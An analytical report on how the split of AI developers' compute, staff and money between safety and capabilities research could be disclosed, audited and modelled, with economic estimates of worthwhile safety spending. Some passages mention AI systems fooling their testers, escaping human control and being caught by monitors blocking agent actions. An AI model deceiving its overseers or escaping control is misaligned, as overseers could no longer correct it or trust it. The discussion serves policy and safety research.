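A company could choose any of these and pass an honest audit. After the slowdown, it could announce that safety's share of its R&D had risen more than sixfold, even though the compute for safety research had not quite tripled. An audited figure is therefore useful only if readers can see the whole disclosure and calculate the ratios themselves.

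The disclosure doesn't give a safety figure directly, because the scheme only separates capabilities work from everything else. "Other R&D" could include product design work that makes nothing safer. The sampled projects would help estimate how much of the category is safety research. If 24 of the 30 descriptions were of safety research, its share would be roughly 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Safety research would then take between 2.6% and 3.8% of the example company's compute, rather than the category's full 4%.

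### How accurate an audit could be

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then be under pressure to understate their capabilities work, through deliberate misreporting or generous interpretation. They think that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

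If the 6% error means 6% of all compute, the example company's capabilities R&D would lie between 58% and 70%, which is precise enough to show whether the company had cut it to 19%. But its other R&D, reported as 4%, could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. A regulator could therefore use such an audit to enforce a limit on capabilities compute, but not to confirm that a company had raised its safety research from 4% to 6%.

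Safety's share is also harder to verify than the broad uses of compute. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can already verify how much compute a developer has and how it divides that compute between training and inference, or will be able to soon. They can't as easily tell the purpose of a job from the chips it runs on. A researcher who trains a model to deceive people, in order to study how to detect deception, may use the same chips and much of the same code as a colleague who trains a better product. To tell the two projects apart, an auditor needs to read their documents or talk to the people involved.

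Without access to a company, outsiders struggle even to establish the total needed to calculate safety's share. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and that it is debatable whether the chips running those models count as the developer's compute. If a company used 100 units of compute itself, including 4 for safety research, and its cloud partners used another 25 to run its models, safety's share would be 4% excluding the partners' compute or 3.2% including it.

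IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government and industry to develop better verification technology together. Its recommendations include prize competitions, test sites for AI hardware and a data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from the start of 2027. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, these duties include reviewing the framework at least once a year, publishing and justifying any material change within 30 days, and issuing transparency reports about their models.

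These duties concern risks and procedures. None of the three laws requires a company to state how many people work on safety, what they cost or how much compute they use. A company could comply with a safety team of 10 or 1,000, as long as it published an accurate framework and followed it.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to giving the staff responsible for severe risks appropriate people, money and computing power, but the code doesn't set an amount or ask companies to publish one. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks, and keep records of evaluations and safety measures for at least 10 years in case the office asks for them. Regulators may therefore learn more about a company's safety work than the public does.

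American federal rules add little to what outsiders can check. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* describes the White House framework as a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and criticises it for not clearly defining which models it covers. Testing a model can show whether it is dangerous, but not how much the company spent on making it safe.

Dean and Larsen want misreporting to be punished, so they suggest that companies start by putting their compute disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a company carries out its framework, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, roughly what it cost to run Anthropic for 15 minutes in the first half of 2026. That helps explain why Dean and Larsen want companies, as soon as possible, to make the disclosures in financial reports or under a regulation with stronger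 penalties instead.

The Illinois law may eventually help too. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If a company's framework included how it splits compute between safety and capabilities, those audits might cover that split.

### What companies told the AI Safety Index

Without a legal duty to disclose, companies choose what to tell the public, and they have been disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI developers on their openness, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Compute was one of the areas with major gaps in disclosure.

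The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asks companies for the name and purpose of each technical safety team and its approximate number of full-time-equivalent staff. It tells them to count each person only once and to distinguish product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from long-term research. Complete answers would have settled much of the disagreement between McAleese's and Olson's counts. The survey has no question about safety budgets or compute.

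In its 2025 answer, Anthropic named four areas of work (alignment science, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards) "and more", but gave no staff numbers. The 2026 answers were similar. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, and Meta named its teams. The only headcount in the comparison the institute prepared for its reviewers came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, which reported "10+" technical staff working on product safety. A list of teams shows which problems a company works on, but not how many people work on them.

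OpenAI told the institute that the OpenAI Foundation had committed to invest at least $1 billion within 12 months, with AI resilience as a core focus. But that is the non-profit's money, so outsiders can't learn the company's own safety budget from it.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, four of the nine companies, didn't respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, which may make some companies less willing to cooperate.

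The Index's grades can't be used to check how much companies spend on safety. A panel of seven experts bases them on published policies, research, test results and survey answers, so Anthropic's C+, the highest overall grade, isn't evidence that it spends the most. The grades may still reflect it when a company does very little on safety. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is consistent with Olson's count of two or three people.

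### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than answering surveys. When it published its compute figures, it announced that evaluators from several organisations would work inside the company and monitor measures such as the compute split. They would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. In October 2026 it gave a team from METR employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

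METR had already used such access to examine, over 11 weeks, how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff saw data on training compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR didn't try to check a safety share, but an auditor would need the same kinds of records to do so.

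Readers can't retrace METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR could check the 6% figure in the same way, publishing its own estimate and margin of error but not the logs. That would be much better than Anthropic's word alone, but readers would have to trust METR because they couldn't check the figure themselves.

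Who pays the evaluators also affects how far readers can trust them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to provide some of them, even though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without standards, a company could let evaluators examine its models closely while showing them little about its budget.

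In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require every frontier developer to accept measures including testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

### Cost, trade secrets and relabelling

Outside checks should cost a large developer little compared with what it spends on compute, though companies could still object to the expense. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's part averages $200 million a year, about 1% of what it was spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Most of that will pay for work such as testing models, so checking the compute split alone should cost much less. The burden would be heavier for a small developer with a dozen safety staff. A bigger constraint than money may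 be the shortage of qualified auditors that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of.

Spending on evaluators also makes the safety share harder to interpret. If Anthropic counted the $200 million a year it spends on evaluators as safety spending, that would equal more than a third of all the grants Manifund lists for 2025, but it might not pay for any safety research.

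Trade secrets are a more serious objection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Disclosures every two weeks could show competitors when a company had started a large training run, and descriptions of 30 projects could give away research ideas. Annual totals would reveal less. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less important than verification. If only auditors and regulators saw the details, companies could protect their secrets, but nobody else could calculate the shares in the table above.

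Relabelling is the hardest problem to solve because it can happen without anyone lying. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Suppose a regulator told Dean and Larsen's example company to devote 10% of its R&D compute to safety. The company devotes 4 of its 68 units to safety and would need 6.8. It could reach the target without changing any researcher's work by reclassifying 2.8 units of borderline work, less than 5% of its capabilities R&D, as safety.

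The random sample would expose crude relabelling. The relabelled work would make up 41% of the 6.8 units, so about 12 of the 30 sampled projects would come from it. But many of those projects might have some safety benefit, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and an auditor might have no clear grounds to object to them. Dean and Larsen propose that companies state explicitly that they don't misclassify capabilities work. They expect that chief executives and boards would want to check this statement carefully before vouching for it.

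A strict rule limits relabelling, but it gives a company near its limit on capabilities work a reason to drop safety research that also improves its models. Casper and colleagues treat this as a problem for any system of compute accounting. They propose seven principles meant to keep the count practical and hard to game without discouraging companies from managing risks.

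## What can a ratio of inputs show about the balance between safety and capabilities?

Even an audited ratio would count only inputs, meaning the people, chips and money that go into each kind of work. People often cite such a ratio to show that safety is falling behind, which is a claim about results. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei urged AI companies in September 2026 to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, which implied that safety was behind. He may be right, but a low safety share doesn't prove it, because the outcome also depends on how much work remains on each side.

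Suppose researchers need a certain amount of effort to build an AI system that could escape human control, and another amount to learn how to control it. Safety researchers finish first if

capabilities work remaining ÷ safety work remaining > capabilities effort per year ÷ safety effort per year.

Safety researchers could finish before capabilities researchers at a ratio of 12 to 1 in favor of capabilities if the remaining capabilities work were 20 times as large as the remaining safety work. They would finish last at a ratio of 2 to 1 if the two amounts of work were equal. Counts of staff, money and compute help to estimate only this ratio, and nobody knows how much safety work remains.

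### Average and marginal return

A ratio also doesn't show what more safety spending would achieve. The average return is the total result divided by the total spent, while the marginal return is what the next unit of spending adds. Imagine two safety fields that each receive $4 million, compared with $40 million for capabilities. Both have a ratio of 10 to 1, and both have produced 20 useful findings:

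| Spending | Findings in a field running out of ideas | Findings in a field building its tools |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 10 | 2 |
| Second $1 million | 6 | 4 |
| Third $1 million | 3 | 6 |
| Fourth $1 million | 1 | 8 |
| Average per $1 million | 5 | 5 |

In the field that is running out of ideas, a fifth million would probably add almost nothing. In the other field, early money paid for software and data that made later projects easier, so a fifth million might add 10 findings. A funder deciding where to put that million needs to know the marginal return, which can't be worked out from the ratio or the average.

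The side that gets more investment doesn't necessarily have the lower marginal return. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns that would stop capabilities research from speeding up further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

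One experiment suggests that a little extra compute can produce a lot of progress in safety research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company asked AI agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using roughly $18,000 of compute. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every half minute in the first half of 2026.

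But the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Many safety problems have no such score, so the same $18,000 would probably buy much less progress on them.

### Combining staff and compute

The staff ratio and the compute ratio differ when one side uses more chips per person:

compute ratio = staff ratio × (compute per capabilities researcher ÷ compute per safety researcher)

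Suppose a company has 10 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher and uses 94% of its R&D compute for capabilities and 6% for safety. Anthropic's compute would be split this way if everything outside its 6% for safety were capabilities work. Safety would have 9.1% of the researchers but 6% of the compute, so each capabilities researcher would use about 1.6 times as much compute as each safety researcher. If a fifth of the researchers worked on safety and the compute split stayed the same, the difference per person would be almost fourfold. This doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers have too little compute, since their work usually needs less, as Anthropic cautions.

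Neither ratio is enough by itself. Researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, and compute is useless without ideas to test, as Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Economists combine such inputs with a production function, a formula for how much output they yield together. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, proposed one for AI R&D in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

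progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

In this formula, 10% more labour raises the rate of progress by 5.4%, and 10% more compute raises it by 4.4%. Applying it to the example gives

10^0.55 × (94/6)^0.45 = 3.55 × 3.45 ≈ 12.

The combined ratio of capabilities to safety effort is therefore about 12 to 1. It lies between the staff ratio of 10 to 1 and the compute ratio of 15.7 to 1 because the two weights add up to 1.

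Greenblatt is unsure of the weights and also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and assumes that only compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress, mainly because this is plausible and keeps the model simple. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Weight on labour | Weight on compute | Combined ratio if staff are 10 to 1 | Combined ratio if staff are 4 to 1 |
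|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 11.4 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 12.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 13.7 to 1 | 10.4 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 15.7 to 1 | 15.7 to 1 |

The weights make little difference when the staff and compute ratios are close, and a lot when they are far apart.

A bigger problem is that "labour" in Greenblatt's formula means how fast the existing staff work, not how many there are. Hiring ten times as many people helps much less than making the existing staff ten times as fast. If, for illustration, ten times the staff achieved only as much as the original staff working five times as fast, the combined ratio would fall from 12:1 to about 8:1.

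Greenblatt also proposed the weights only for capabilities research, and only for changes of less than about 30-fold. Safety research may need different weights. A proof about how an AI system would behave takes hardly any compute, while an automated search for inputs that make a model misbehave can take a great deal. If so, the 12 to 1 ratio would no longer have a clear meaning, because a unit of effort would mean different things for safety and capabilities.

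Even a correct ratio of safety to capabilities effort wouldn't measure their relative progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises research effort to a power of 1 or less, because people working in parallel may get in one another's way. If the power were 0.5 for both safety and capabilities, 12 times the effort would produce about 3.5 times the progress. The model also allows ideas to become easier or harder to find as a field advances. Safety researchers might make more progress per unit of effort if their field is younger and still has easy discoveries left, or less if its problems are harder from the start.

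If safety had the same weights as capabilities, the formula implies that moving one of the 94 units of capabilities compute to safety would raise safety progress by about 7% and lower capabilities progress by about 0.5%. The effects differ mostly because one unit is a sixth of safety's existing compute but only about 1% of capabilities compute.

Adding researchers without adding compute could be much less effective than adding both. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which labour can't fully replace compute. With its example settings, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast and a hundred times as much makes it 6 times as fast, but no amount of labour can make it more than 32 times as fast. A safety team that can't get more compute may gain little from doubling its staff, even though that would halve the ratio of capabilities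 staff to safety staff.

### Why safety can grow quickly and still lose share

If capabilities resources grow at a yearly rate of c and safety resources at a rate of s, then

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + c)/(1 + s).

The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending rises whenever capabilities spending grows faster, even if safety spending is also growing quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You finds that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. If the funders on Manifund's list keep to their plans, their safety grants will grow by 227% in 2026, to 3.27 times their 2025 level. With Anthropic's compute spending quadrupling in a year, the ratio of that spending to those grants would rise by 22% (4/3.27 ≈ 1.22).

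If both rates continued for three years, grants would be 35 times as large, but the ratio would be only 83% higher. Neither rate is likely to last that long. Anthropic's spending also includes chips used to serve customers, so its capabilities research may be growing faster or slower than the total.

The same thing can happen inside a company. Suppose Anthropic's capabilities compute quadrupled every year while its safety compute tripled. After three years, safety researchers would have 27 times as much compute, but their share of the total would have fallen from 6% to 2.6%.

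A falling share is harmless if safety researchers face a fixed list of problems, because they would still be working through it faster than before. It matters more if the amount of safety work needed grows with AI use, as it does for monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or over 20,000 actions. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. If Anthropic's agents did four times as much work and behaved no better, the company would have four times as many transcripts to check.

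Only about 50 of those 100,000 transcripts reach a human reviewer each week, though. AI does the rest of the checking, so the company can expand monitoring a great deal without hiring many more people.

### What headcounts miss when AI does research

Counting people measures research labour well only if people do most of the research. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, meaning that it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By August 2026, more than 90% of the work involved Claude at least as a collaborator, IT之家 reports, though none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic had Claude models study and grade a sample of about 15,000 tasks to get these percentages, so they depend on Claude's grading of its own contribution.

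Estimates of how much this speeds up researchers vary widely:

- Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that its Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.
- In a survey by METR (2026), people reported median speed gains of 3 times, but gains of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR sees reasons to doubt that even these gains are so large.
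- Greenblatt guessed that Mythos helped Anthropic about as much as having its staff work 1.55 times as fast without AI. He thought a fourfold speedup was very unlikely.

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. An engineer with an AI agent may write far more code, including code that wasn't worth writing before. Staff who work faster still have to wait for experiments to run. In Greenblatt's formula, AI R&D would progress only 2.15 times as fast if staff worked four times as fast with the same compute.

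By autumn, the effect was probably larger. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has accelerated twofold, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of this acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, because a company whose researchers work faster has reason to give them more compute, which also speeds up progress. A headcount would miss both the AI assistance and the extra compute.

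The headcount ratio would still measure relative labour correctly if AI made safety and capabilities researchers equally more productive, but not if one side gained more. With 10 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, the true labour ratio would be 13.3 to 1 if AI doubled the productivity of capabilities researchers and raised that of safety researchers by 50%. If those gains were swapped, it would be 7.5 to 1. Anthropic's poll covered its research teams together, so it doesn't show which side benefited more.

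Headcounts also leave out the work of AI agents. The 800 hours of agent work in Anthropic's supervision experiment equal 20 working weeks for one person, but they would appear in the company's accounts only as $18,000 of compute. As agents take on more research, the labour ratio will depend more on how companies divide compute between safety and capabilities.

For example, suppose a team has one safety researcher and 10 capabilities researchers, and their agents do the work of another 110 people. If 6% of the agents' work goes to safety and 94% to capabilities, like the compute in the earlier example, safety has the equivalent of 7.6 people and capabilities has 113.4. The ratio of capabilities to safety labour is then about 15 to 1, close to the compute ratio, while the headcount ratio is still 10 to 1. A company could also improve its headcount ratio by hiring more safety researchers while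 giving most of its new agents to capabilities.

### Neglect or untried effort

In a 2023 essay, Aschenbrenner treated a 300 to 1 ratio of capabilities to safety as evidence that the world was neglecting alignment. One commenter called the same ratio the reason they still had hope, because "humanity has not tried to solve alignment yet". In that view, slow progress by 300 people is weak evidence of what 30,000 could do, and a low ratio would have been worse news because it would have meant that a huge effort had already failed.

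Both readings can be true, since a problem can be neglected and also easier to solve than its record suggests. But the hopeful reading requires that more effort would help, which other commenters doubted. One argued that capabilities researchers need to find only one way to improve a system, whereas safety researchers have to find every way it could go wrong, can't test today's methods on future systems, and may not get a second chance after a serious failure. If that is right, safety could fall behind capabilities even at a ratio of 1 to 1.

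Another commenter saw no evidence that alignment is solvable. Someone who agrees has less reason to want more safety researchers and more reason to want slower capabilities work, even though the ratio is the same.

Commenters also disagreed with Aschenbrenner about what was holding the field back. He wrote that OpenAI would gladly hire more alignment researchers but that few good ones existed. A reader replied that people can hardly become good at this research without access to nearly state-of-the-art models, and that Google DeepMind's alignment team, to which the reader had applied, had only a few places. If the reader was right, training another thousand applicants would have achieved little without more jobs and more access to models.

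## Where do proposed targets for the safety share come from?

Most proposed targets for the safety share come from judgement rather than calculation. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked for a third of AI research budgets without deriving the fraction, and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, offers a quarter of all compute as an example. Economists have calculated how much safety spending would be worthwhile, but their answers depend on guesses about how dangerous AI is and how much the spending would help. The targets are also shares of different totals, so 8% of one can require far more money than 33% of another.

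### A third of R&D budgets

In their *Science* article, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They preface this with "Given the stakes" but don't explain the number. Elsewhere they argue that safety problems are unlikely to go away as models improve, that few people have worked on many of them, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. These arguments support spending much more than the world does now, but they would support a quarter or a half equally well.

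The only hint of where the one-third figure comes from is a remark that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Safety and capabilities funding would be equal only if the remaining third of the budget went to something else, such as fitting existing models into products. Bengio and colleagues may have meant "comparable" loosely.

They want the money to pay for work including interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and better ways to supervise models that can fool their testers. It would also pay for work on robustness, reducing bias, and tools to defend society against AI-enabled cyberattacks. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, much of the robustness work wouldn't count towards the target.

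The five leading developers spent very roughly $30 billion on research in 2025, so devoting a third to safety would have taken about $10 billion. EA Crux Project guesses that safety budgets inside frontier companies totaled $400 to $700 million that year, so they would have to grow 14- to 25-fold. The real increase would be smaller if companies already do some of the listed work under other names.

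A company could spend a third of its R&D budget on safety without giving safety a third of its compute. For example, if 80% of the budget goes to compute and 20% to staff, spending half of the staff budget on safety provides 10 of the 33.3 percentage points. The company could then reach the target by giving safety about 29% of its compute.

### Jones's cost-benefit model

Economists can avoid choosing a fraction by asking what reducing the risk is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people at risk. Many AI experts think the risk of a catastrophe from AI is at least that large, so Jones asked whether similar spending would be justified. He counted any spending that lowers existential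 risk from AI and measured it as a share of GDP.

The calculation needs three inputs:

- **The value of a life.** US agencies that set safety rules use about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.
- **The risk.** Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period if nobody spends anything to prevent it. He calls this conservative. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.
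- **The effect of spending.** He assumes that even unlimited money could remove only half of the risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. Nobody has measured either number.

When spending is fairly small, the best share of GDP to spend each year is approximately

share = (risk × removable fraction × value of life) − 1/(effectiveness × years).

Jones works through a case with a risk of 0.5%, half the usual figure. The formula measures the value of life in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023, so a $10 million value of life is about 180 years' worth for a 40-year-old. Jones reduces this to about 120 because that person will have lived a quarter of their remaining years by the time the danger arrives ten years later, and because people value future benefits somewhat less. The first term is then 0.005 × 0.5 × 120, or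 0.30, and the second is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.20. The difference is 0.10, which means spending 10% of GDP every year for ten years. Solving the model exactly gives 8.3%.

With the full 1% risk, the exact answer is 15.8% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0 and 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the simulations gave at least 1% of GDP. A third gave zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

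*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with the help of AI, reports that Jones recommends spending between 1 and 8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) But most of Jones's simulations give a figure above 1%, and 8% is their average, so the two numbers don't form a range. Also, 8% of American GDP is about $2.3 trillion, not $1.5 trillion.

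### A problem with the costs

A simple check casts doubt on Jones's numbers. Under his main assumptions, spending an entire year's income would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a remaining life is worth 120 years of consumption, or $6.7 million, that reduction is worth about $17,000 per person but would cost $56,000. Yet the spending recommended in his paper is even higher, at 15.8% of income a year for ten years, which adds up to more than a year and a half of income.

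The cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. In the equation, ten years of spending reduce the risk, but only one year's cost is compared with the value of a life. Including the cost of all ten years has the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Assumptions | Share of GDP from Jones's equation | Share of GDP if all ten years' costs count |
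|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Risk of 1% (his main case) | 15.8% | 0% |
| Risk of 1%, only a fifth of it removable | 5.9% | 0% |
| Risk of 1%, with some concern for future people | 29.5% | about 5% |
| Risk of 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones's broad conclusion therefore holds for someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' median of 5 or 10%, but it doesn't follow from the 1% he considered conservative.

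The row on future people shows Jones's test of altruism. His other results count only people alive today, but here he adds a future population as large as the present one and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. A larger future population would raise the share further, and he acknowledges that choosing its size is a philosophical problem as well as an economic one.

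### Whether the money would save more lives elsewhere

Even if spending on AI safety is worth its cost, another use of the money might be better. Charity evaluators estimate that the best malaria programmes save a life for about $5,000. At that rate, a billion dollars would save 200,000 lives. With 8 billion people in the world, a billion dollars of AI safety spending would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000, to save as many lives on average.

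Under Jones's main assumptions, the effect of the first billion dollars is about 200 times lower than that. But he was modelling a programme that would cost trillions, so his assumptions are a poor guide to what a small field could do with its next billion. If the field's best projects still lack money, they could easily be hundreds of times more effective than the average project in a programme a thousand times larger. Counting future generations also favours preventing extinction over funding a malaria programme, which protects far fewer future people.

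The objection is about which spending should come first, so it doesn't show that the right amount for AI safety is zero. A rich country can pay for more than one priority, and American agencies already approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each life saved.

### Paying to remove the risk entirely

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a second economic model to compare a future with risky advanced AI to one in which AI is certain to turn out well but people give up part of their consumption every year forever. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption a year to remove the risk, even if the risk is as low as estimated by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks such fears are exaggerated.

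That 10% is the most people should pay for complete safety, not a recommended budget. If 2% of consumption could remove the risk, the other 8% would be wasted. The model also doesn't show how much to spend on reducing the risk if no amount could remove it. Growiec and Prettner still conclude that the world invests far too little in safety, since present spending is close to zero as a share of consumption.

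### Gan's model and who gives up the compute

Gan models one company's compute rather than a country's income. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. In Gan's starting scenario, 5% of compute goes to safety, and the chance of losing control of AI during this period is 75%.

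Some of the danger builds up with time, because a dangerous model could do harm in every month that a company runs it. The rest comes from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger from then on. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs the first kind of danger.

Gan measures the price of safety by the services that customers lose. He first chooses how much they should give up, and the safety share follows from that choice. These are the results if the share stays constant and all the extra compute comes from customers:

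| Services customers give up during takeoff | Safety's share of all compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 15% | 58% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 41% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 31% |

The model therefore gives no single right share. Each row asks more of customers and brings less additional safety for every service they lose.

For the same 11.5% sacrifice, spending early lowers the risk further, from 58% to 51%. In Gan's best plan of this kind, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls to 5% by the time AI is halfway through its gains in capability. Early safety research protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less because the company still has few chips and its models are less useful. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a similar plan reduces it to 14%.

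Whether safety's compute should come from customers or capability research depends on what happens after takeoff. Finishing capability research frees half of the company's chips. If customers can use those chips immediately, they lose a lot with every month of delay, so it is better to take safety's compute from customers during takeoff than to slow capability research. If they can't, delay does little harm, and capability research should give up some compute too.

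The answer also changes when capability research uses more than about 64% of the company's compute, because taking a little from it then causes less delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But that 73% includes serving free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

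### What the fall from 75% to 51% assumes

Gan took the 75% risk from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also suggested that a careful slowdown could reduce it to 40%. He treated the slowdown as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would lower the risk to 40%. The model's estimate of how much safety research reduces risk is therefore based on one group's guess.

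The results are sensitive to that guess. In one test, Gan made safety research a quarter as productive and left the dangers unchanged. Giving safety a constant 14.5% of compute then reduced the chance of catastrophe only from 97.9% to 96.8%. In another test, he dropped the assumption that danger ends with takeoff, and the same policy reduced the chance from almost 100% to 99.3%.

He also assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something just by studying the models it already runs, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Under these assumptions, raising the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth, and raising it from 5% to 25% speeds it up by 62%. If extra compute helped more than that, larger targets would be easier to justify.

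### The AI Futures Project's minimums

In the AI Futures Project's own proposal, Lifland and colleagues instead want to enable the US government to slow frontier development. One of their options is for the government to tell companies how to divide their compute. For example, at least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities, or one unit for every five that go to safety. Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down leaves 20% for capabilities.

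Lifland and colleagues suggest applying the full limits once AI can fully automate software engineering. Until then, they recommend trials with a safety minimum of 5 to 20%. They chose 5% as a starting point because it would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. They give no similar reason for the 25%. They drew up the proposals in about a week and present the percentages as examples for a regulator to adjust.

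The 25% proposal would also require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, or donate the compute to outside safety groups. A company that secretly used this compute for capabilities would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Regulators would then have less need to decide whether each project was really safety research. However, researchers might avoid experiments that would reveal valuable company secrets, even when those experiments would be the most informative about safety.

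Anthropic's safety research probably takes 2 to 4% of its compute, so a 25% minimum would be 6 to 12 times the current share. Safety researchers might struggle to use that much compute well at short notice, which is one reason to start with a trial.

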